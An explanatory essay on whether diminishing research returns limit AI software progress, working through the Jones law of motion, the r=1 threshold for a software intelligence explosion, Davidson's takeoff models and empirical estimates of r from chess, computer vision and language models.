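# Do diminishing research returns limit AI software progress?

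## What "ideas are getting harder to find" means, and why the threshold is one

Research tends to yield less as a field matures. The easy discoveries come first, and a steady rate of progress then takes more and more researchers. Economists have found this pattern in computer chips, farming and drug development. Whether it will also slow progress in artificial intelligence now matters in practice, because AI systems have begun to do AI research. According to figures from the developer Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August.

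Suppose that share reached 100% while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and their work would improve the software again. Forecasters call such a self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion, or a software-only singularity. Diminishing returns work against it, because each improvement enlarges the research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. In the simplest growth model, the outcome depends on whether a single ratio is above or below one.

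### What Bloom and colleagues measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), the best-known work on the pattern, defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The growth rate is proportional, so a rise from 100 to 110 counts the same as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. The effective number of researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It therefore includes spending on laboratories and machines.

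For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output as growth in total factor productivity (the part of economic growth not explained by more labour and capital) in each decade since the 1930s. It measures research input as investment in intellectual property from the national accounts, converted into a number of researchers. The number of researchers rose many times over while productivity growth did not rise, so growth per researcher fell by about 5% a year, halving roughly every fourteen years. For Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, the paper adds up semiconductor research at more than 35 companies, counting research at conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba in proportion to the semiconductor share of their patents. The doublings continued, but each came to require more than 18 times as many researchers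 as in the early 1970s.

The wage is a weak point in this method. If colleges have admitted less talented students over time, graduate pay understates how fast the wage of a good researcher has risen, and the count of researchers comes out too high. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeats the calculations with two other deflators. Research productivity for Moore's law still falls by 5.6% to 5.8% a year. Productivity rises in only one series, one of the two for cotton, by more than 2% a year.

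### The law of motion

Both sides of the AI dispute use an equation that Jones proposed in 1995, and that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take as the starting point of their survey of estimation methods:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, the level of the technology. For AI, A is the software level, which measures how much useful output a fixed amount of computing power yields. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

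The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β = 0, past progress has no effect on the growth rate. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. The exponent λ measures returns to scale in research at a given time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below one, the pace less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case where β = 0 and λ = 1, so a constant number of researchers sustains a constant growth rate forever.

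The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When effort and technology both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, or roughly the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research. Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 comes to about 21 doublings. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, which is a little over four doublings, so r is about 5. Bloom and colleagues in effect set λ to one, and accordingly report a β of 0.2 for Moore's law. The estimate is the same under both of the alternative deflators.

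The estimates of r for the economy as a whole are very different. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts the 2020 paper's r at about 0.32, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1. Epoch AI's replication gave a lower value, 0.25, while the alternative deflators raise r to about 0.4.

### Where the threshold comes from

In an ordinary economy, research effort grows for reasons outside the equation: more people, bigger budgets. Full automation ties it to A. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then E = cA, and software that gets twice as much out of each chip doubles the workforce. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

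(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only when r exceeds one. Intuitively, each doubling of research produces r doublings of A, and each doubling of A doubles research once, so one doubling of research leads to more than one further doubling only if r exceeds one.

The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is set to one and the first doubling takes a year. The value of 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for computer chess, and 1.26 is an estimate for computer vision.

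| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (US economy) | 3.1 | 4.4 | about 740,000 years |
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 1.2 | 1.15 | 21 years |
| 1 (threshold) | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 5.7 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement. At 0.32, the feedback fades almost immediately, with the second doubling taking more than four years and the third taking nineteen. The paths for 0.83 and 1.26 differ much less over the first few doublings, when an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

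At r = 1.26, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years, which no real technology can achieve. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below one because software will run into computational and physical limits, so progress accelerates only while r stays above one. The rate of acceleration also depends on λ. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.26, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

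The model treats thinking as the only input to research and leaves out experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The estimates of Bloom and colleagues also don't isolate the effect of labour, because the research spending they use covers equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only labour grew, as would happen in a feedback loop with a fixed supply of chips.

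### Harder to find, and still accelerating

In Bloom and colleagues' sense, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires β to be below λ. Both conditions are met when β is between zero and λ, as with Moore's law, where the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold but r is about 5. So the finding that progress takes more and more researchers does not by itself count against an explosion. Whether one is possible depends on how fast the research requirement rises relative to the technology.

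An essay in an OECD book uses corn yields to separate two readings of "ideas are getting harder to find." Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. In proportional terms, progress slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%, which means that ideas got harder to find under Bloom and colleagues' definition. In absolute terms, progress did not slow. In the law of motion, constant absolute gains from constant effort correspond to β = 1, which is exactly the threshold when λ is one. Diminishing returns therefore stop the loop when a fixed research effort yields shrinking absolute gains, not just shrinking percentage gains.

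The estimate of β for corn also depends heavily on the choice of input. Bloom and colleagues compare corn yields with spending on corn-specific research, which rose steeply, and find a β between 3.7 and 6.4 under the alternative deflators. With total agricultural research as the input, β is about one. Erdil and colleagues treat this as a general problem. In a young field, such as AI, a narrow measure of research often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, and it is rarely possible to tell from the data which measure is right.

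### What A has to measure

The derivation assumed that E = cA. The threshold is one only if A is measured in units such that doubling it doubles the research workforce. If doubling A enlarged the workforce by just 41%, so that E grew with the square root of A, acceleration would require an r above two.

Inference efficiency fits the requirement best. It is the fall in the computing power needed to run a model at a given performance. If that computing power halves, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Training efficiency is the fall in the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given performance. When it improves, a developer can train a more capable model on the same chips, but it is unclear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues get E = cA for this case only by assuming that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to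 the gain, which they call "potentially questionable". The assumption could also underestimate the effective number of researchers, since a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own work on computer vision, where the data measure training efficiency and the threshold of one is less meaningful.

The contrast between 5 and 0.32 also depends on units, because the first figure is based on chip density and the second on national productivity. Erdil and colleagues observe that it can be unclear whether a series, its logarithm or its exponential is the best measure of A. If Bloom and colleagues had used the square root of chip density, r for Moore's law would have been 2.5. Neither figure measures how many more researchers a better technology would supply, so neither can serve as a forecast for AI.

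### Challenges to the premise

Some economists reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find at all. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, begin with a puzzle about managers. If research productivity in private firms had really fallen by 8% to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, firms should have noticed and cut back. They spent more. (The puzzle is weaker than it looks, since a 1% improvement is worth more in a bigger market and can justify a higher price.)

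Their statistical evidence is stronger. It comes from Census Bureau records on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual establishments. In the first period, doubling an owner's research spending was associated with a productivity gain of about 0.7% at its establishments the following year. By the last period, the gain was about 1.3% (the elasticity rose from 0.010 to 0.019). The return on an extra dollar of research capital rose from 8.8% to 23.5%, on the common assumption that such capital loses 15% of its value each year.

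Ando and colleagues argue that national productivity growth did not pick up because ideas become obsolete faster. Firms find useful ideas more effectively, but rivals overtake those ideas sooner. They reach this conclusion mainly by elimination. A firm should invest until the return on research equals its cost, so a return that more than doubles implies that the cost rose to match. Yet the price of research barely moved relative to other prices, its tax treatment improved, and real interest rates fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018. The remaining explanation is that research loses its value faster. This argument is only as good as its list of possible explanations, but a second result supports the conclusion. Firms cut their own research when rivals in the same industry spend more, and this response has become much stronger since 1990.

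If this is right, part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense, and national productivity growth understates what researchers discover. The economy-wide r of 0.32 would then be too low as a measure of discovery. But r is output growth divided by input growth, so to bring it up to one, the true level of technology would have to have grown more than three times as fast as measured productivity. Nothing in the Census results implies a gap that large. The elasticity of 0.019 can't be used in place of r either, because the regressions compare firms within the same year and so remove the common trend from which Bloom and colleagues infer β. The obsolescence argument does undermine applying 0.32 to AI, because when a rival's algorithm makes a laboratory's old one worthless, the best available software has still improved.

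Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, reach a similar conclusion using patents. They matched patents to US firms from 1977 onwards and found that patents per real research dollar rose, and that the elasticity of a firm's patent grants to its research spending almost doubled, from 0.26 to 0.48. They also object to how Bloom and colleagues infer β, because a β fitted separately to each industry and period will always match the data, and slowdowns that regulation or market structure may have caused will be attributed to scarce ideas.

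Patents capture only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues concede, and a patent count measures absolute output, not proportional growth. If every patent added equally to A, a steady or rising number of patents per unit of research would imply a β of one or less and, with λ at one, an r of at least one. Ideas could still be getting harder to find in the proportional sense. But this conversion from patents to r is hard to take literally, because doubling the stock of patents does not double anyone's research workforce.

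## How Davidson's takeoff models use diminishing returns

Tom Davidson's takeoff models apply the law of motion to a technology that enlarges its own research workforce. The most detailed one is in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which the funder Open Philanthropy published. Davidson uses it to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by the wages people earned from it in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if switching to AI would be profitable and take less than a year, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

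### From fixed trends to research returns

Davidson starts from *Bio Anchors*, a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train AI with human-level abilities. Cotra estimated how much computation this would take with the algorithms of 2020, then projected how fast the available computation would grow. Better algorithms count as extra computation: if they halve the operations needed for a given result, each operation is worth two of the old ones. What grows is therefore effective compute:

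effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Cotra assumed that each of the three factors would double about every two to three years, at least at first, regardless of research spending. Davidson adds an estimate of the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The best guess is that the latter needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training. The evidence for this gap is thin. The improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a factor of about 100,000, while the relation between brain size and IQ suggests about 100. Davidson considers any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible. At Cotra's initial growth rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 11 years.

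The Bloom-style equation replaces two of Cotra's three trends. Instead of doubling on a schedule, software and hardware each double r times whenever cumulative research doubles. While research grows at a steady rate, this gives the same exponential growth as the fixed trends. When research growth speeds up, the equation predicts faster progress than the fixed trends do. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.

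For hardware, Davidson compares semiconductor research spending, taken from Bloom and colleagues, with the computation a dollar buys, and gets an r of 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The model uses 5.2, which is based on Epoch AI's 2006 to 2022 prices for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. At that value, each doubling of computation per dollar takes only 14% more research than the one before.

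Davidson sets r at 1.25 for software, so each doubling takes 74% more research. OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, and Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation had estimated that research on computer vision grew by about 20% a year. Together these give an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this, which is a judgement and brings r close to the threshold. Cotra had made a similar adjustment, arguing that researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would make slower progress on something nobody has yet built. In Davidson's simulations, r ranges from 0.8 to 5.

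As long as humans do the research, the new equation changes little. Davidson expects software research to grow by 25% a year once companies and governments realize how valuable AI could be. Multiplying that by software's r of 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year, compared with Cotra's 28%. Hardware research growing at 17% a year would eventually raise hardware growth to 88%. But r applies to cumulative research, which has built up over half a century, so new spending raises its growth rate slowly, and hardware takes more than ten years to reach the faster pace.

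The model also includes a penalty for parallel research, with λ at about two thirds, so twice as many researchers working at once make progress about 1.6 times as fast. An AI researcher that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human is therefore worth ten times as much as 1,000 AI researchers working side by side at human speed. The penalty doesn't change the long-run forecast, because the historical data fix only the product of λ and Davidson's r (the λ/β of the law of motion), and r itself excludes duplication. A lower λ does slow takeoff, because it lengthens the delay before a surge in research shows up as progress.

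### Automation closes the loop

The model links the share of tasks AI can do to the largest training run so far. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks after a run worth 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36. In the simplest version, research effort is then

E = L^(1−f) C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks AI does. When f is zero, only people matter. When f is one, research effort is proportional to effective compute, as under full automation. In between, AI adds f times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI contributes more than the 25% growth in human research once f passes a quarter.

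Better software speeds up further AI progress in two ways. It makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can take over more tasks, and it lets the same chips run more AI workers on the tasks already automated. Better hardware does both as well, but more slowly, because factories have to produce the new chips first, while a new algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip.

The full model gives smaller gains from automation than the formula does, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and the remaining human work limits total output. Automating half of the tasks at least doubles output, since people can move to the other half, but raises it at most eightfold, however many AI workers there are. Automating three quarters of the tasks raises output between fourfold and 64-fold.

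The model's fixed list of tasks is a weakness because people may invent new work that AI can't do. Davidson concedes that this objection has some force, but replies that the model already gives unautomated tasks more weight as automated ones become abundant. A new task can then count as a new use of an existing skill. This reply addresses the concern about growth better than the one about measurement, because it is unclear what "100% of tasks" refers to if the list keeps changing.

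### Three years, and what moves the result

The forecast changes a good deal as the model becomes more detailed.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Cotra's initial growth rates | 11 |
| Faster human investment, simple calculation | 8 |
| Faster human investment, with delays and bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with automation feeding back | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |

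Feedback from automation makes the largest difference, shortening takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Takeoff is even shorter in the simulations, mainly because they exclude input combinations that would imply AI had already automated more of the economy than it actually had. Excluding them lowers the typical gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In four fifths of the runs, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years. For research tasks alone, the median is 4.3 years.

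Software returns rank fourth among the inputs that affect takeoff speed, behind the computation needed to train human-level AI, the size of the gap and the penalty for parallel research. Davidson doesn't give a takeoff time for a different r, but estimates that an r of 2.5 instead of 1.25 would bring human-level AI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. In the simple calculation without automation, doubling r doubles software growth and shortens takeoff from eight years to a little over six. For comparison, reducing the median training requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^31 cuts the simulated median takeoff time from 2.9 years to 1.7.

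The model assumes that progress is smooth and that companies deploy AI without delay. Davidson adjusts for both by hand. A sudden jump in ability could cross even a wide gap quickly, so he raises the chance of takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points. He lengthens the other scenarios to account for slow deployment and the work of gathering training data. After these adjustments, his median takeoff time is still three years, but he gives a one in ten chance that takeoff lasts more than 20 years.

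Hardware and software progress can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields and the budget for chips is fixed. Each time cumulative research in both fields doubles, the number of times effective compute doubles is the sum of their r values. An r of 0.6 in each field would therefore be enough for acceleration if new chips arrived without delay. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, make the general point that spillovers between research sectors and reinvested output can both offset diminishing returns. So an r below one in software rules out acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but not in an economy that keeps building more.

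### Isolating the software loop

New chips take time to make, so the fastest possible feedback loop involves only software. The 2023 report estimates about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself, and a likely total improvement of about 300-fold before it slows.

Even an accelerating loop speeds up gradually. With twice as many AI researchers, the second doubling of software would take half as long as the first if it needed the same amount of work. Diminishing returns mean it needs more work, so it takes more than half as long. Davidson concludes that a very abrupt takeoff would probably have to come from the transition to full automation, when the research workforce suddenly grows. A doubling that needs four million researcher-years would take 100 million AI researchers only weeks, whether or not r is above one.

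Eth and Davidson (2025) consider the software loop alone and argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, builds on that work to estimate how fast and how far AI software would progress. Its scenario begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on.

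Research labour rises 900-fold at that moment, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to speed up by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because the extra researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same computing power for experiments. A simple economic model with both effects gives a factor of 15. When five AI researchers were asked directly about overall progress, their answers implied a factor of about 10 for software. When they estimated the sources of the gain one by one, the total was 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

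What happens next depends on r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Nearly 60% of that range is above one on the logarithmic scale the simulation uses. The speed of any acceleration also depends on how much extra labour helps. In the simulation, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 23% faster, equivalent to a λ of 0.3 for labour alone. At the median values, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled.

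The best-known result is a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year. A year of AI progress here means a year at recent rates, from software and computing power together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software would have to improve at an average of six times its recent pace to produce three years of AI progress in one.

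Under the model's assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding a factor of six. Comparing this with the published results shows that the headline number would be almost the same if r were exactly one and progress never accelerated after the initial speed-up.

| AI progress at recent rates | Forethought simulation | Initial speed-up only, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
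| 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, but feedback matters much more for short bursts. The 60% figure therefore mostly reflects a judgement about how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers would help, and is weak evidence about diminishing returns.

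Davidson and Houlden test two objections to the structure of their model. The first is that developers must train each new generation of AI from scratch, so long training runs could slow the feedback loop. In a variant where part of each software gain goes into shortening those runs, the results barely change. The second is that AI will have accelerated research gradually before full automation, leaving fewer easy gains. A variant with a gradual build-up gives a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year and raises the chance of ten years in one to 32%. This is not a clean test of the objection, because the variant also starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and more room for improvement, and Davidson and Houlden suspect that these inputs explain the more dramatic result.

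### How far software can improve

The limits that eventually push r below one also determine how long an acceleration can last. Software will never be efficient enough to match a top human expert while running on a pocket calculator, for example. Once software reaches its limit, doubling research no longer doubles software efficiency even once, so r is zero.

In both the 2023 model and Forethought's, r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in software and reaches zero at the limit. If software starts D orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the limit, progress therefore accelerates for the first D(1 − 1/r) of them, where r is the starting value. At the median values, r = 1.2 and D = 11, acceleration ends after just under two orders of magnitude. With r at 2.4, it would last for more than six. After that, progress continues but slows. Davidson and Houlden warn that, instead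 of falling in a straight line, r might stay high until software is close to the limit, or drop early because further gains need very large experiments.

They estimate the distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, starting from a comparison with the human brain. They put a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 operations and guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, or two to six allowing for uncertainty.

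They expect gains of another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the human level. The largest would come from training on more data. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 data points over 30 years. Under the scaling rules for language models, a smaller system trained on more data could match the brain with a tiny fraction of the computation. They estimate this gain at a factor of 10 to 100,000. More relevant and better-presented data could add a factor of 9 to 3,000. The remaining gains would come from escaping the brain's physical constraints, combining the best of human variation, improving the learning algorithm and coordinating without language.

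The high estimates multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, which the authors cut to ten because some of the gains may overlap. They call the exercise guesswork, and past gains provide little support for the upper end. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, progress could still jump when AI takes over research, but there would be little room for each improvement to speed up the next.

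### From r to calendar time

Chan and colleagues calculate dates from research returns using a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. With those values, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. Because the exponent λ − β is 0.39, software must become about 370 times as good for progress to speed up tenfold. Reaching that level in 17 months implies that software initially doubles in quality roughly every five months.

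The date depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated work is usually assumed to make the increase less than double. If λ were instead 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use for labour, and r and the starting pace stayed the same, the exponent would fall from 0.39 to about 0.08. The tenfold speed-up would then take more than six years and require an improvement of about 12 orders of magnitude. Under Davidson and Houlden's straight-line decline, with the median distance to the limit, r would drop below one after about three orders of magnitude.

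## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Davidson's r of 1.25 for software came from dividing one growth rate by another and halving the result. Others have since tried to measure r more carefully, which requires records of how much some kind of software improved and how much research went into it. Few fields have both, and the best records are for a chess program.

### Computer chess

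Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests per day. To measure A, they start from Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. A faster computer also raises a program's rating, so they convert Elo gains into equivalent increases in computer speed, with about 99 points equal to a doubling. This gives 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024 of how much computing time better code has saved.

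They fit the law of motion to the two series, allowing for random noise and occasional jumps, such as Stockfish's abrupt improvement in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The best fit puts λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it just over one standard error below the threshold of one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value exceeds one.

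Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives a very different estimate of r, 2.4. But this method is valid only after both series have settled into steady exponential growth. Stockfish would have improved even if the number of tests had never risen, and this method attributes all of that improvement to the growth in testing.

### Four fields with one data point each

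For most other software, researchers know only the average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues estimate r for four such fields, measuring research effort by the number of people who published on each subject. The fields include SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources.

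| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

A single average can't determine the three constants in the law of motion. Erdil and colleagues therefore start with a deliberately vague prior, whose 90% range for r runs from 0.03 to 37.5, and update it on that average. This narrows the intervals a lot, but it assumes the equation is right, which one data point cannot test. The prior also treats steady exponential growth as the typical case, so the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are almost identical to the estimates from simple division. If division overstates r for computer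 vision as much as it does for chess, the true value is about 0.5.

Some of the inputs have even less evidence behind them than the rest. For example, Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are the best. They provide some evidence that research effort matters at all, since the model fits significantly better when the pace of progress depends on the number of tests (p = 0.004). The same check on the US productivity data does not find a significant improvement (p = 0.13). Research and productivity rise so closely together in those data that nearly seventy yearly observations are only about as informative as three for estimating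 λ and β separately. Another advantage of chess is that A measures running time, which is close to inference efficiency, whereas the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn.

Epoch AI still calls the evidence inconclusive. The chess estimate does not rule out an r above one, and among the other four fields, only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the chess data, since developers may run more tests when the engine looks promising, which could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Research on a chess engine may also not resemble research on language models.

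### Language models, by papers and by budgets

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), apply the same Bayesian method to language models. Using the number of research papers as the input, they estimate r at 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, they estimate 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09). The central estimate for reinforcement learning is also above one, with an interval of 0.38 to 2.71. A year earlier, the vision estimate was 1.44 using the same search categories, so these estimates can change quite a bit between attempts.

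The estimates of the separate exponents look less plausible than the estimates of their ratio, r. Some estimates of λ are above one, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the estimates of r are more reliable.

Papers also miss most of what AI companies do, so Ho and Whitfill try a second method based on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. It divides the growth of software efficiency by a weighted average of the growth in computing power and staff:

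r = g_A / (w g_K + (1 − w) g_L)

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means a threefold increase each year. Training efficiency (g_A) grew at 1.1, spending on computing power (g_K) at 1.3 and staff (g_L) at 0.85. The weight w is the share of the research budget that goes to computing power. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries suggests 0.59, and a more detailed calculation gives 0.75. With the midpoint of 0.67,

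r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The choice of weight hardly matters, since r is 0.99 at one end of the range and 0.93 at the other. Software growth matters much more. If g_A were 1.15 instead of 1.1, r would be one, and the computing power needed for a given performance would halve every 7.2 months instead of every 7.6. No existing measurement is nearly precise enough to distinguish these two rates.

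This method also divides growth rates, which gave the wrong answer for chess, but it is more reliable here because OpenAI's research effort grew much faster than Stockfish's. Under the law of motion, progress takes roughly 1/(λ g_E) years to settle into its steady rate, where g_E is the growth rate of research effort. With the λ from chess, that is about eleven years for Stockfish, as long as its whole record, and about two years for OpenAI.

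### Which way the errors run

Language model research borrows from other fields. For example, residual connections, now a standard part of language models, drew heavily on work in computer vision. OpenAI also builds on academic research that its budget doesn't cover. Ho and Whitfill expect that staff and computing power have grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. Including these academic inputs would lower the measured growth rate of research effort, so leaving them out probably makes the estimate of r too low. The bias is small if ideas from outside the companies rarely work at the scale of the largest models, which Ho and Whitfill consider possible.

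Using papers as a proxy for labour probably has the opposite effect. Many people at AI companies train models and publish little. By simple division, an r of 1.89 implies that the number of papers grew by roughly 70% to 80% a year, whereas OpenAI's staff more than doubled annually and its spending on computing power nearly quadrupled. If company research drives progress, papers understate the growth in effort and the estimate of r is too high. This accounts for most of the gap between 1.89 and 0.96.

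Estimating r by dividing the two growth rates assumes a constant rate of progress. In the law of motion, progress accelerates only when r is larger than that ratio. So if reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) have sped up software progress, as Ho and Whitfill suspect, the estimate is too low. If progress has been slowing, the estimate is too high, as with Stockfish.

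Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Chan and colleagues list later training and better software for using tools among the missing gains, and conclude that the true r could be higher. The omission is a bigger problem for the budget method, because OpenAI's staff count includes the people who produce those gains.

The last weakness is the use of training efficiency as a proxy for inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the two have similar returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers some evidence by comparing growth rates from earlier research, which were 1.17 a year for inference efficiency and 0.99 for pretraining efficiency. On those figures, using training efficiency makes the estimate of r slightly too low. Prices for running models have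 fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but they also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run.

Some problems would remain even with better data. Economists developed the law of motion for economies growing by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress at once, even though experiments take time to run. Ho and Whitfill think controlled experiments would now be more informative than further statistical analysis. They propose, among other things, testing how much software progress comes from better training data, because a large share would make an explosion less likely.

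### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

All of these estimates treat software as one quantity, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Chan and colleagues doubt this, as does Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the human workforce and the stock of chips fixed.

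If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold everything up, as in Davidson's takeoff model. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines the pace. Each condition has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

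capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the ceiling on research output about sixfold. That ceiling is the output the humans could achieve with unlimited AI help, so research reaches it only if efficiency also keeps improving.

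Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four rates. Half the weight goes to the inference rate of 1.17, which is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among pretraining (0.99), computer vision (0.92) and an estimate of 0.09 that counts only language model improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Dividing the average, 0.92, by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

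Whether the estimated returns are above or below one depends on small choices. With equal weights on the four sources, the efficiency returns would be 0.92. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's 1.15, which includes experimental compute, would give 0.80. Tadepalli also cites growth of only 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector, which would put the returns above four.

| Estimate | Basis | r | Range |
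|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
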